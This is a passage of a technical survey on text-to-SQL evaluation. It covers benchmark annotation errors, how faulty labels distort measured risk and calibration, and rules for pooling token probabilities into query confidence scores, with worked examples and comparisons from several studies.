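*SynSQL* (Habibollah and Rafiei, 2026) instead uses a language model to write a small database that fits the question. A query must return the same result as the reference query on both this database and the original one. This lowered the accuracy of five systems on BIRD by 5 to 9 points. The language model isn't given the reference query when it writes the data, but the reference query's result is still the standard for correctness.

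### Correct queries that fail because the reference is wrong

One question in Spider-Realistic, a reworded part of Spider, asks for the mobile phone number of a student named Timmothy Ward. The reference query returns nothing because it searches for `'timmothy'` and `'ward'` in lower case, while the database stores the names with capitals. A model wrote a query that returned the number, but execution match marked it wrong.

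Jiamiao Liu and colleagues found several recurring faults of this kind. In a database of cars, fuel economy is stored as text, so the reference query for the most economical model sorts the values alphabetically and returns a Citroën. A query that converts them to numbers returns a Mazda. Another reference query joins two tables without a condition for matching their rows and returns fifteen names instead of five.

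A stricter comparison can make the effect of a faulty reference query worse. In an example from Klopfenstein and colleagues, a question asks for the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The reference query contains the condition `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`, which was meant to exclude two values but excludes only the first. It happens to return the right date of birth on BIRD's own database, so a correct query passes. But the solver finds a database on which the two queries return different results, so the correct query fails. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 differences by hand and found that the reference query was at fault in more than half, the generated query was at fault in 26%, and the question was ambiguous in 10%.

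Three groups have estimated how common such faults are, and their figures differ because they counted different things.

*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) reports errors in 263 of 498 questions (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev, a selection from BIRD's development set, and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions with public reference queries (62.8%). An AI agent ran test queries and reported suspected errors, then people checked each report and looked for similar errors in other questions. These rates include ambiguous questions and false background information as well as faulty SQL. For instance, one BIRD question asks about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but its "evidence" sentence equates this with K-12, which includes kindergarten.

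Alrashed and colleagues used a language model to write small test databases and the expected answers. About 1,067 reference queries from BIRD, Spider and a third benchmark, KaggleDBQA, failed these tests. They checked 90 of the failures by hand and estimated that 674 of the 1,067 were faulty or belonged to ambiguous questions, with a 99% confidence interval from 359 to 910. For BIRD, the estimate was 349, or about 23% of the development set. This is a lower bound because they did not check the reference queries that passed.

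The third estimate covers only faulty reference queries. Jiamiao Liu and colleagues recruited two experts to check 153 of the 508 questions in Spider-Realistic, and estimated from these that 17.5% of all the reference queries were faulty, with an interval from 12.2% to 22.8%. So nearly one in five questions could plausibly have faulty SQL, and the broader rates of Jin and Zhu show how many more have some other defect.

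These faults affect a system's measured accuracy. Jin and Zhu corrected 48 of 100 randomly chosen BIRD questions and ran 16 systems on both versions. On average, 16.4 results per system changed from wrong to correct and 8.0 from correct to wrong. Some results changed because the systems wrote new queries for reworded questions. But one system, CHESS, had 12 results become correct where only the reference query had changed, and in 11 of those cases its original query already matched the corrected reference. In five of the 12 cases, the annotators had left out `DISTINCT` when counting.

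### How the labels changed a promised 10% risk

*Certified Against Which Oracle?*, by Jiamiao Liu and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed test of how labels affect a confidence measure. It used all 508 questions of Spider-Realistic and four models specialised in SQL: Kwai-AutoSQL in two sizes, OmniSQL-32B and XiYanSQL-32B. Each model wrote 50 queries per question for each of three random seeds. The researchers grouped the queries that returned the same result. The system answered with a query from the largest group, and its confidence score was that group's share of the usable queries. If 35 of 50 usable queries agreed, the score was 0.7.

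The system answered only when the score reached a threshold, which the researchers set for a nominal risk of 10%. As in the measure that Traub and colleagues propose, this risk is a share of all questions, so a system that answers half its questions and gets 20% of those answers wrong has a risk of 10%. The rule uses half of the questions, with labels, and picks the lowest threshold for which

(wrong answers + 1) / (questions + 1) ≤ 0.10

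With 254 labelled questions, the rule allows 24 wrong answers. It adds one to both counts, which makes it slightly cautious, and 25/255 is just below 0.10 while 26/255 is just above. If new questions come from the same source as the labelled ones, the average risk on them is at most 10%. This guarantee, known as conformal risk control, covers only answers that would be labelled wrong.

The researchers set the threshold on half of the questions, using labels from Spider's own database, as earlier studies had done. They measured the risk on the other half and averaged it over 200 random splits. With the same kind of label, the risk was close to the 10% target. When they relabelled the same answers with the test suite, it rose by 10.2 points for the larger Kwai model, 9.5 for OmniSQL, 8.1 for the smaller Kwai model and 3.1 for XiYanSQL. Splits that kept databases separate gave similar results,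 and the increases ranged from 2.73 to 10.23 points overall. The risk could not have fallen, because the suite includes Spider's own database and can only reject more answers, so the experiment established only the size of the increase.

The problem also affects scores that aren't based on agreement. The researchers repeated the test with five other scores, including two computed from token probabilities. The suite raised the measured risk for those two by 2.7 to 9.1 points.

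Next, two SQL experts judged 1,028 different answers from two of the models. They saw the question, the schema and the generated query, but not the reference query, the score or any automatic label, and they had to run each query. They agreed on whether an answer was correct in 97.9% of cases.

| Labels used to count wrong answers | Risk, XiYanSQL-32B | Risk, Kwai-AutoSQL-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Spider's own database | 9.9% | 9.8% |
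| Test suite | 13.0% | 20.3% |
| Experts | 20.0% | 17.2% |

If the experts were right, the true risk was about 20% for one model and 17% for the other, not the promised 10%. The test suite underestimated the risk for XiYanSQL and overestimated it for Kwai, so a stricter automatic label can't be relied on as an upper limit on the risk.

The next table explains why. Its counts follow from the percentages in the study and leave out answers without a clear expert verdict.

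| Suite label and expert verdict | XiYanSQL-32B | Kwai-AutoSQL-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the suite, experts said correct | 335 | 299 |
| Passed the suite, experts said wrong | 72 | 53 |
| Failed the suite, experts said correct | 36 | 72 |
| Failed the suite, experts said wrong | 21 | 41 |

The experts rejected 17.7% and 15.1% of the answers that passed the suite, and only 36.8% and 36.3% of those that failed it. For XiYanSQL, 72 of the 93 wrong answers had passed. One likely reason is that a model's query can contain the same mistake as the reference query, so both return the same results on every database. Overall, the suite's results matched the experts' judgments slightly less often than results from Spider's own database did.

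Some of these findings are firmer than others. The researchers preregistered some analyses, which means they wrote down the method and criteria before they had the data. They chose others afterwards (post hoc), which makes it easier for a result to look stronger than it is.

| Finding | Analysis | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| The suite raises measured risk by 2.73 to 10.23 points | Preregistered | Automatic |
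| Using the suite throughout lowers suite-measured risk by at least 3 points | Preregistered; true for three models, not for XiYanSQL | Automatic |
| Questions flagged by an AI for a faulty reference are faulty more often than others it examined (54.8% against 20.0%) | Preregistered | Experts |
| The risk is 20.0% and 17.2% | Post hoc | Experts |
| Experts reject 15% to 18% of passing answers and about 37% of failing ones | Post hoc | Experts |
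| About 17.5% of the reference queries are faulty | Post hoc | Experts |
| Of the answers that match on Spider's own database but fail the suite, 26% are real errors | Post hoc | AI |

For the last row, an OpenAI model classified 521 answers in two separate passes. It attributed most of the other failures to ambiguous questions (37%), faulty reference queries (21%) and unrealistic data in the suite (16%). Experts have tested only the faulty-reference label. They confirmed 91% of the flagged questions with a suspected fault that both passes identified and neither called borderline, but only 28% of those where the passes agreed with some doubt.

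The AI labels also produced a misleading result, because the researchers applied them to all the answers that had failed the suite but still counted every answer that had passed as correct. With these labels, the risk was 3 to 5 points lower than the system had reported with its original labels. With expert labels, which covered both passing and failing answers, it was 7 and 10 points higher.

The expert results cover two models and one random seed, and all four models come from the Qwen family. The researchers chose the risk measure and Spider-Realistic after an earlier attempt on ordinary Spider questions missed its target. Rewording the questions does not seem to cause the effect, since the smaller Kwai model's increase was 7.5 points with the original wording and 8.1 with the new wording.

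### How wrong labels make a sound score look over-confident

Suppose 1,000 queries each have a score of 0.9, and 900 of them are correct. The score is perfectly calibrated. Now suppose that the labels reject 20% of the correct queries and accept 55% of the wrong ones, which is close to what the suite did with Kwai's answers:

- Of the 900 correct queries, 720 keep the label "correct".
- Of the 100 wrong queries, 55 get the label "correct".

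The labels then show 775 correct queries, or 77.5%. The score appears to be 12.5 points too high, although nothing is wrong with it.

For a calibrated score p, if the labels reject a share a of the correct queries and accept a share b of the wrong ones, the observed share correct is

p × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × b

A calibrated score looks over-confident when p × a is larger than (1 − p) × b. With the rates above, this happens for every score over about 0.73. Below that, a calibrated score looks under-confident. Queries scored 0.5 would appear to be correct 67.5% of the time. A reliability diagram would show over-confidence at high scores and under-confidence at low ones, and a correction fitted to these labels would make calibrated scores worse.

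This calculation assumes that label errors are equally common at every score, which may not be true in practice. Label errors can also hide over-confidence. If the prompt wrongly says that "grades 1 to 12" means K-12, a model will probably write the faulty query with high confidence, and the query will be marked correct because the reference has the same fault.

Wrong labels distort tests of other checking methods in the same way. Alrashed and colleagues tested their checker, which runs queries on small invented databases, and it appeared to reject 16.9% of correct queries. After allowing for faulty reference queries, they estimated the true rate at about 4.2%.

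### A labelling procedure

The evidence supports using automatic labels for the whole test set and expert labels for a part of it.

1. **Screen the reference queries.** Run each one and look for empty results, numbers stored as text and joins without a condition. Where a corrected dataset exists, use it. Jin and Zhu released two corrected versions of BIRD Mini-Dev, one that changes only the SQL and one that also repairs ambiguous questions. If a question changes, the model has to write a new query and compute new scores.

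2. **Fix the rules of comparison.** Decide in advance whether row order, repeated rows, column order and extra columns matter. Row order should usually count only if the question asks for an order.

3. **Give each query two automatic labels.** Use the benchmark's own database for the first and a test suite for the second. For BIRD, an equivalence check or an invented database can replace the suite. If a confidence score depends on how many sampled queries return the same rows, label it with different databases or with experts, because such scores look better under labels from the databases that grouped the queries.

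4. **Audit passing and failing queries by hand.** Check every query on which the two labels disagree, a random sample of those that passed both tests and another of those that failed both. Questions on which several good systems all disagree with the reference deserve a separate check. Klopfenstein and colleagues found 36 questions on which all ten systems matched the reference on BIRD's database but differed from it on another. The reference was faulty in 31 of them, and only two were real errors by the systems.

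5. **Keep the reviewers blind.** Two people who know SQL should run each query without seeing its score, the reference query or the automatic labels. They need four possible verdicts: correct, wrong, ambiguous question and unable to judge. An AI reviewer can help to decide what to check first, but its labels should not replace theirs.

6. **Weight the results by group size.** Say that 700 of 1,000 queries pass both tests, 70 pass only the first and 230 fail both. Reviewers find 15 wrong queries in a sample of 100 from the first group, 25 among all 70 in the second, and 60 in a sample of 100 from the third. The estimated number of wrong queries is 700 × 0.15 + 25 + 230 × 0.60 = 268, or 26.8%. Calibration measures computed on the audited queries need the same weights.

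7. **Report the results under each type of label.** Give accuracy, AUROC, ECE and the signed gap for both automatic labels and for the expert labels, with confidence intervals. State which labels set any threshold, how often the reviewers agreed, how many questions were ambiguous and whether those were left out. If the automatic labels show over-confidence and the expert labels do not, correct the labels before adjusting the scores.

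## Combining token probabilities into one score for the query

Once the labels are reliable, the next step is to build a score to test against them. Dave and colleagues describe three current approaches to estimating confidence: combining token probabilities, comparing several sampled queries, and using the results of running them. The first approach extracts the probabilities of the relevant tokens and combines them into one score with a pooling rule.

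### Keeping only the tokens of the query

Model providers usually return the logarithm of each token's probability, called a "logprob". A logprob of 0 means a probability of 1, −0.02 means about 0.98, and −0.60 means about 0.55. Adding logprobs is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, and it avoids products too small for a computer to store.

The list of logprobs covers more than the query. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* describes a setting that returns the logprob of every token in the model's message, which may contain an introductory sentence, a code fence (the backticks that mark a block of code), the SQL and an explanation.

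Including the model's explanation can ruin the score. Suppose the SQL has 40 tokens with a probability of 0.98 each, and the explanation has 60 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each. The product is 0.446 for the SQL alone but less than one in a million for the whole message, mostly because the explanation could be worded in many ways. Including a code fence raises a mean, because its tokens are nearly certain.

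Extraction takes three steps:

1. Find the positions in the message where the SQL begins and ends.
2. Join the token texts in order and keep the tokens that fall between those positions. A token can straddle the boundary, for example by combining a semicolon with a line break, so the rule for such tokens should be the same for every query.
3. Check that the kept tokens spell out the query that the database ran. If other software added a `LIMIT` clause or the model rewrote the query after an error, the old probabilities belong to a different query.

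Anyone computing the score must also decide whether to include the token that ends the query. Suppose a model writes `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM author` and omits the condition on the name. Every token in this query may have a high probability, and the uncertainty may appear only in the next token, where the model gave 0.55 to stopping and 0.40 to `WHERE`. The token that ends the query is the semicolon if there is one, and otherwise the closing code fence or the special token that ends the message. If the product leaves this token out, it is the probability that the model's text starts with this query, whether or not the query ends there.

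A software agent may write several queries and look at the results before it answers. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) combines logprobs from all the steps an agent takes on a question about medical records. One of its measures averages the logprobs within each step and then averages the steps, so a step of ten tokens counts as much as one of a hundred. Another takes the lowest logprob from the whole process. Such measures can detect uncertainty in an early step that no longer shows in the final query, but they can also lower the score because of an uncertain first attempt that the agent later corrected.

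### Temperature and constrained decoding

Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. At temperature T, the software replaces each probability p with

p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens)

In the Adam query, the model gave 0.70 to a percent sign and 0.25 to `Adam`. If a single other token had the remaining 0.05, the percent sign's probability would rise to 0.88 at a temperature of 0.5 and fall to 0.54 at a temperature of 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, so every query generated at a temperature near zero would get a score close to 1.

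Whether the logged values include this change depends on the software. According to an answer in the vLLM forum thread *Given a completion text for a fixed prompt text, how to calculate*, vLLM, a program for running models, computes logprobs from the model's raw output, before temperature scaling. vLLM's `processed_logprobs` mode instead returns the values after temperature and after filters that remove unlikely tokens. Raw values are safer because they stay comparable when someone changes the sampling settings. Unlike Platt scaling, a change of temperature can change how queries rank, since its effect on each token depends on how the model spread the rest of the probability.

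Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* warns that the chosen token may differ from the top candidate, which sometimes happens at temperatures above zero. The score must use the chosen token's probability, because using the top candidate's would hide the places where the model wrote a less likely token.

Constrained decoding forces a model to follow a format or grammar. At each step, the software rules out tokens that would break the rules and shares their probability among the rest. Suppose the model gives 0.60 to the table name `authors`, which doesn't exist, 0.38 to `author` and 0.02 to other valid names. Ruling out `authors` raises the probability of `author` to 0.38 / 0.40 = 0.95. The raw 0.38 reflects the model's error about the schema, while the 0.95 reflects its high confidence in `author` among the names that exist. Only a test on labelled queries can settle which predicts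 correctness better, but a data set should not mix the two.

Constraining a model's output can also remove the token probabilities. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reported that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 returned an empty list of logprobs when their output had to follow a fixed format.

### Which models return token probabilities in late 2026

Many of the strongest commercial models don't return token probabilities, especially when they reason before answering.

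| Model | Token probabilities |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | Not available |
| OpenAI GPT-6.1 Sol | Not available, because its reasoning cannot be turned off |
| OpenAI GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning turned off |
| Google Gemini 3 series | Not available |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Flash | Available when a developer tested it |
| Anthropic Claude | Richardson could not get them |
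| Models run on one's own computers | Available through software such as vLLM |

The OpenAI entries come from the company's *Changelog* (2026), which states that GPT-6 Astra does not support logprobs, and from *Using GPT-6*, which tells developers to remove requests for logprobs unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Sol does not allow that setting. The changelog entry for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released on November 17, 2026, does not mention logprobs, so developers would have to test whether these models support them.

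In March 2026, developers in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* tested several models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off. All returned the chosen token's logprob, but some gave a server error when the developers also asked for alternative tokens. The four pooling rules below need only the chosen token's logprob.

*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced logprobs for Gemini on Google's Vertex AI service in July 2025. By August 2026, J_Kvt, a developer on Google's forum, found in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that neither model returned them, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did. A reply in the thread confirmed that this was intentional for the whole 3 series.

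Turning reasoning off to get logprobs may make the model write worse SQL. With reasoning on, the logprobs would measure something different, even if the provider returned them. A model that has worked out a complete query in its reasoning only needs to copy it into the answer, so each copied token would have a probability near 1. The probability of the answer would then depend on the reasoning as well as the question and the schema, and it would not reflect any doubt that the model had resolved while reasoning, whether correctly or not.

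### Scoring a query with a second model

A team can get around these limits by having a second model score the finished query. The team gives that model the question, the schema and the SQL, and records the probability it assigns to each SQL token given all the tokens before it. Because the query is already written, the second model can compute these probabilities in one pass, without generating any text.

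The result measures how likely the second model would have been to write the same query. This can help when the two models make different mistakes. If the first model chose a wrong column with a probability of 0.95, the second may give that column only 0.30. But the second model will also give low probabilities to harmless differences in style, such as lower-case keywords or short table aliases. If both models learned the same mistake, the second model's probabilities will not reveal it.

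The two models may also split the text into tokens differently. One may treat `author_name` as two tokens and the other as four. These differences affect some pooling rules more than others.

### Four pooling rules

Let p₁ to pₙ be the probabilities of the n tokens in a query.

| Rule | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Product | p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ | The probability of this exact text |
| Geometric mean | (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n) | The probability per token that would give the same product |
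| Arithmetic mean | (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n | The share of tokens expected to stay the same if each were drawn again after the same earlier tokens |
| Minimum | the smallest of p₁ … pₙ | The probability of the least likely token |

**Product.** Using the product as a confidence score assumes that a query is more likely to be correct when the model was more likely to write exactly that text. The product's penalty for length makes sense if long queries offer more chances to make a mistake, but not if the extra tokens involve only choices of style. The product is the only one of the four scores that doesn't depend on how the text is divided into tokens. If a model gives `author_name` a probability of 0.55, it doesn't matter whether this is one token at 0.55 or two tokens at 0.55 and 1.

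**Geometric mean.** The geometric mean removes the penalty for length. Using it assumes that a 100-token query is as likely to be correct as a ten-token query with the same mean logprob. Ranking queries by mean logprob gives the same order. So does ranking them from lowest to highest perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts a text, because perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean.

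**Arithmetic mean.** The arithmetic mean lets high token probabilities offset a low one. For a query with 39 tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.01, the arithmetic mean is 0.966, the geometric mean is 0.883, and the product is below 0.01. Entezari Maleki and colleagues note that the arithmetic mean may penalize a very unlikely token too little when that token is a column name or part of a condition.

**Minimum.** This method scores a query by its lowest token probability, on the assumption that a query is only as reliable as its least certain token. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme used it in early work on confidence. A query with one token at 0.55 gets the same score as a query with five such tokens, if no other token is lower. The score also doesn't separate uncertainty about meaning from uncertainty about style. If a model splits its probability about evenly between `COUNT(*)` and `COUNT(author_id)`,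 the minimum is at most about 0.5, although both may return the right number.

*Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) also looks for the weakest token in a query, but it uses the highest entropy instead of the lowest probability. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. It measures how uncertain the choice was, regardless of which token the model picked, so in the earlier example it would be the same for a percent sign at 0.70 and an `Adam` at 0.25. Computing entropy exactly requires the probabilities of all possible tokens. ChatGPT doesn't provide these, so the study used the mean logprob for a system based on it. The clinical study computed entropy from only the five most likely tokens, which can make the result too low.

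### The product does not assume independent tokens

Entezari Maleki and colleagues describe the product as the right formula if each token is an independent event. This is a misunderstanding that can make the product look less justified than it is. The chain rule of probability holds for any two events, whether or not they are independent:

Pr(first and second) = Pr(first) × Pr(second, given the first)

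By the chain rule of probability, the probability of the whole query is the product of all its token probabilities. The tokens don't need to be independent, because a language model computes each token's probability from all the tokens before it.

Suppose a model is choosing between the column `shipment_id` in a table of shipments and `invoice_number` in a table of invoices. It gives `shipment_id` a probability of 0.60. Once it has written that column, it gives the shipments table 0.99, because the column is in that table. The probability of writing both is 0.60 × 0.99 = 0.594. If the two choices were independent, the table would have a probability of about 0.60 whichever column came before it, and the product would be 0.36. Because the table's probability already takes the column into account, multiplying the two probabilities does not count the same uncertainty twice.

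### A worked example

The four queries below are invented. A and D are correct, while B and C each contain a wrong column name that the model gave a probability of 0.55.

| Query | Token probabilities | Product | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 40 at 0.98 | 0.446 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.98 |
| B, wrong | 11 at 0.999 and one at 0.55 | 0.544 | 0.951 | 0.962 | 0.55 |
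| C, wrong | 59 at 0.999 and one at 0.55 | 0.518 | 0.989 | 0.992 | 0.55 |
| D, correct | 12 at 0.98 | 0.785 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.98 |

The product ranks the wrong query, B, first because A's 40 slightly uncertain tokens lower the product more than B's single very uncertain token does. The other three rules rank A first.

C has the same doubtful column as B, but 48 additional confident tokens raise the geometric mean from 0.951 to 0.989. As a result, both means rank the wrong query C above the correct query D, while the product and the minimum rank D first.

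The minimum ranks every pair correctly here, but only because the low-probability tokens are also the wrong ones. If every token in D had probability 1 except for a harmless choice at 0.50, the minimum would rank D below both wrong queries. The best rule depends on how low-probability tokens are distributed in real queries and which of them lead to errors.

### A comparison on 31 databases

Ramachandran and Sarawagi made the first broad comparison of these rules for text-to-SQL in November 2024. They used 1,034 questions on 20 Spider databases and 1,534 questions on 11 BIRD databases. For each question, they had one query written by CodeS, a seven-billion-parameter model built for SQL, and another by a model they call GPT-4. However, they give the second model's identifier as `gpt-3.5-turbo-16k`, an older GPT-3.5 model. The appendix lists GPT-4 without a version, so it is unclear whether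 GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 wrote those queries.

The researchers labelled a query correct if it returned the same results as the reference query, ignoring the order of rows and columns. Four open models scored the finished queries: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, CodeS and Codestral. Only CodeS scored any queries it had written itself, so the results are mostly evidence about scoring with a model that did not write the query.

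The table gives the AUROC for each rule.

| Benchmark | Scoring model | Product | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | Llama 8B | 0.785 | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.689 |
| Spider | Llama 70B | 0.797 | 0.580 | 0.603 | 0.655 |
| Spider | CodeS | 0.746 | 0.539 | 0.541 | 0.636 |
| Spider | Codestral | 0.788 | 0.598 | 0.606 | 0.663 |
| BIRD | Llama 8B | 0.746 | 0.697 | 0.717 | 0.667 |
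| BIRD | Llama 70B | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.708 | 0.655 |
| BIRD | CodeS | 0.730 | 0.631 | 0.618 | 0.651 |
| BIRD | Codestral | 0.757 | 0.694 | 0.705 | 0.670 |

The product came first in all eight rows. On Spider it beat the next best rule by 0.10 to 0.14, which is too large a difference to attribute to chance with this many queries. On BIRD the lead was smaller, at 0.03 to 0.08. The scoring model's size made little difference, since Llama 70B was only 0.012 better than Llama 8B on Spider and about equal on BIRD.

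Ramachandran and Sarawagi conclude that the minimum is the second-best rule and that both means are poor. Their results on Spider support this, but on BIRD both means ranked queries better than the minimum with three of the four scoring models. Entezari Maleki and colleagues later found that the arithmetic mean was the most stable choice, especially when they left out tokens that don't affect a query's meaning.

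Much of the product's advantage over the geometric mean must come from query length. The product is the geometric mean raised to the power n, the number of tokens, so the only extra information in the product is the query's length. With Llama 70B on Spider, the geometric mean had an AUROC of 0.580 and the product had 0.797. The product likely does better because longer queries tend to answer harder questions, and so are wrong more often, and because it avoids the dilution seen in query C, where confident tokens hide a doubtful one.

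If the first explanation accounts for most of the gain, counting the tokens might rank queries nearly as well, and the probabilities would add little. Ramachandran and Sarawagi did not test length as a score by itself. It would be worth including in any repeat of the comparison, since computing it requires no model.

The study also appears to have combined the queries from both models that wrote them before computing its results. Before any correction, the product's calibration error was about 68 points on Spider and 31 on BIRD. These figures match the average accuracy of the two sets of queries, as expected if the sets were combined and nearly all the products were close to zero. On Spider, 77.6% of the queries by the model called GPT-4 were correct, compared with 59.1% of those by CodeS. A score could therefore gain some AUROC just by being higher for queries in the more accurate model's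 style, which wouldn't help anyone who uses a single model.

The product also worked much better on some databases than on others. With Llama 70B, its AUROC ranged from 0.555 to 0.927 across the Spider databases and from 0.661 to 0.834 across the BIRD databases. Some of this spread is due to chance, because many Spider databases have few questions. The researchers also found large differences in calibration when they tested corrected scores on databases with unseen schemas.

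They also tried to adjust for the difficulty of each question. They had a model write ten different queries for the same question and removed those that gave the same result as the query being scored. Then they subtracted the highest product among the remaining alternatives from that query's own product, so a query scored high only if it was clearly more probable than all of them. With CodeS as the scoring model, this adjustment barely changed the AUROC on Spider (0.747, compared with 0.746 for the ordinary product) and lowered it on BIRD from 0.730 to 0.701.

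### Asking a model whether the query is correct

Ramachandran and Sarawagi tested the claim in their paper's subtitle, "No Need to Ask—Just Rescale Model Probabilities", by comparing pooled probabilities with two ways of asking a model whether a finished query was correct. In the yes/no check, the model saw the question, the schema and the query, and chose between A for correct and B for incorrect. The score was the probability of A divided by the combined probability of A and B. In the other method, the model wrote down the probability that the query was correct, as a number between 0 and 1.

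| Method | Model | AUROC on Spider | AUROC on BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Llama 70B | 0.797 | 0.747 |
| Product | Llama 8B | 0.785 | 0.746 |
| Yes/no check | Llama 70B | 0.804 | 0.796 |
| Yes/no check | "GPT-4" | 0.701 | 0.707 |
| Yes/no check | CodeLlama 7B | 0.600 | 0.621 |
| Yes/no check | Llama 8B | 0.489 | 0.588 |
| Stated probability | "GPT-4" | 0.598 | 0.584 |

The claim holds for the smaller models. Llama 8B's answers were no better than guessing on Spider, but the product of its token probabilities worked almost as well as Llama 70B's. Ramachandran and Sarawagi suggest that small models are much better at generating text than at judging it. The product also did better in the results labelled GPT-4, but those results are little evidence about GPT-4 if the model was really GPT-3.5.

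The claim does not hold for Llama 70B. The model's yes/no check did about as well as the product on Spider and 0.049 better on BIRD. The check also had a lower Brier score and a lower ECE on both benchmarks after the researchers applied the same correction to both methods' scores. They describe the two methods as comparable, but all these differences favour the yes/no check.

The comparison on BIRD may have been slightly unfair. The published prompt for the yes/no check has a place for BIRD's "evidence" sentence, but the published prompt for the token probabilities does not. If the researchers used the prompts as printed, the yes/no check was based on information that the product lacked, which could explain part of the check's lead. The two methods were almost equal on Spider, which has no such sentences.

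If the model that wrote the query returns its token probabilities, multiplying them takes almost no extra compute. But if a second model has to read the question, the schema and the query anyway, the yes/no check adds only a short question and one answer token.

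## Weighting the tokens that change what a query means

The product and the mean weight every token equally, so a closing bracket counts as much as a column name. Yet the bracket is often the only possible next token, while the column name determines which data the query reads.

This is why the mean ranked the wrong query C above the correct query D in the earlier example, where C's 59 tokens at 0.999 outweighed its one doubtful column at 0.55. Suppose only ten of C's tokens, including the doubtful one, belong to names. The mean over names alone is then 0.954 for C and 0.98 for D, so the correct query ranks first.

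A product of token probabilities has a different problem, because choices that don't change the query's meaning lower it. Say a model is evenly split between `!=` and `<>`, between `JOIN` and `INNER JOIN`, and between two orders of the same conditions. If these choices are independent and every other token has a probability of 1, the query gets a product of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. All eight versions return the same rows and their probabilities add up to 1, so the model puts all its probability on one meaning. A query with a single even choice between two different columns gets 0.5, four times as much, although it is as likely to be wrong as right.

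### The SQL-aware score, step by step

Entezari Maleki and colleagues tested two remedies. Their schema-linked score keeps only the tokens for table names, column names and the values in conditions. Their SQL-aware score also keeps keywords that affect the result, and it adjusts the probabilities before pooling them:

1. **Drop tokens that don't matter.** These include extra spaces, redundant parentheses and optional keywords, such as `INNER` in `INNER JOIN` and `AS` before an alias.
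2. **Merge letter case.** If the model gave 0.7 to `SELECT` and 0.3 to `select`, the token counts as 1.
3. **Merge order.** `SELECT a, b` and `SELECT b, a` count as the same choice.
4. **Merge synonyms.** The probabilities of `!=` and `<>` are added together.
5. **Merge equivalent expressions.** Examples are `x = y` and `y = x`, or two conditions joined by `AND` in either order.
6. **Pool what is left**, using either the arithmetic mean or the product.

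One of their examples counts the comments with a score above 60. The query is correct, but its plain mean is only 0.79, partly because the model gave `SELECT` a probability of 0.200 and `FROM` 0.701. Neither low probability reflects doubt about which comments to count. The SQL-aware mean is 0.999.

The researchers note that the merges have to be safe. Whether a merge is safe depends on the query and on the labels. A difference in letter case is harmless in a keyword but not in a quoted value, where `'ward'` may fail to match `'Ward'`. Swapping two columns after `SELECT` is harmless only if the labels ignore column order, while swapping them after `ORDER BY` changes how the rows are sorted.

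Dropping tokens is risky because it also discards uncertainty about what else could have stood in the same place. If a model gives 0.55 to `INNER` and 0.40 to `LEFT`, there is uncertainty about which rows the query should return, since a left join also returns rows without a match. Dropping `INNER` removes this uncertainty from the score, because the `JOIN` that follows has a probability near 1. Adding the probabilities of `INNER` and a bare `JOIN`, which mean the same thing, and keeping the sum would preserve it.

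The same problem affects the percent sign. A single percent sign determines whether the count of authors named Adam is right. But in a query for patients with Behçet disease, the model gave 0.700 to a percent sign that Entezari Maleki and colleagues describe as important to the syntax but not to the meaning.

Software also has to work out which tokens form a name. *Semantic-aware Decoding for Diverse Text-to-SQL under Schema Ambiguity* (2026) gives the example of a column called `ISBN`, which a model may write as two tokens, `IS` and `BN`. Its method splits every schema name into tokens in advance and stores them in a tree to track which names are still possible as the model writes. The method does this to generate more varied queries, but computing a confidence score requires the same tracking. If `IS` has a probability of 0.5 and `BN` has a probability of 1, the column contributes two values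 averaging 0.75 to a mean. Multiplying the token probabilities within each name before averaging would give the column a single value of 0.5.

### Merges that need unreported probabilities

The steps differ in how much information they need.

| Step | Probabilities it needs |
|---|---|
| Dropping tokens | Only those of the tokens the model wrote |
| Letter case and synonyms | Those of alternative tokens at the same position |
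| Order and equivalent expressions | Those of a sequence the model did not write |

It is usually possible to combine the probabilities of spellings that differ only in letter case, or of synonyms such as `!=` and `<>`. A service that returns the few most likely alternatives at each position will normally include any spelling with a sizeable probability. The combined value is still an approximation, because if the query contains `!=`, the model computed the probabilities of the later tokens after `!=`, not after `<>`.

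Differences in order are harder to account for. Suppose the model wrote `SELECT a, b`, and at the first position it gave `a` and `b` a probability of 0.5 each. The probability of `SELECT b, a` also depends on how likely `a` was after `b`. The model computed the candidates for the second position after writing `a`, so their probabilities don't include this one.

In their appendix, Entezari Maleki and colleagues assume access to the complete list of candidates at each position, with probabilities that add up to 1. They sum the probabilities of the different orders "as they appear in the candidate lists". But even complete lists don't show what would have followed a token the model didn't choose. The 0.5 for starting with `b` may include 0.3 for queries that select `b` alone. The two orders would then have a total probability of 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, but adding up the candidates at the first position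 gives 1.

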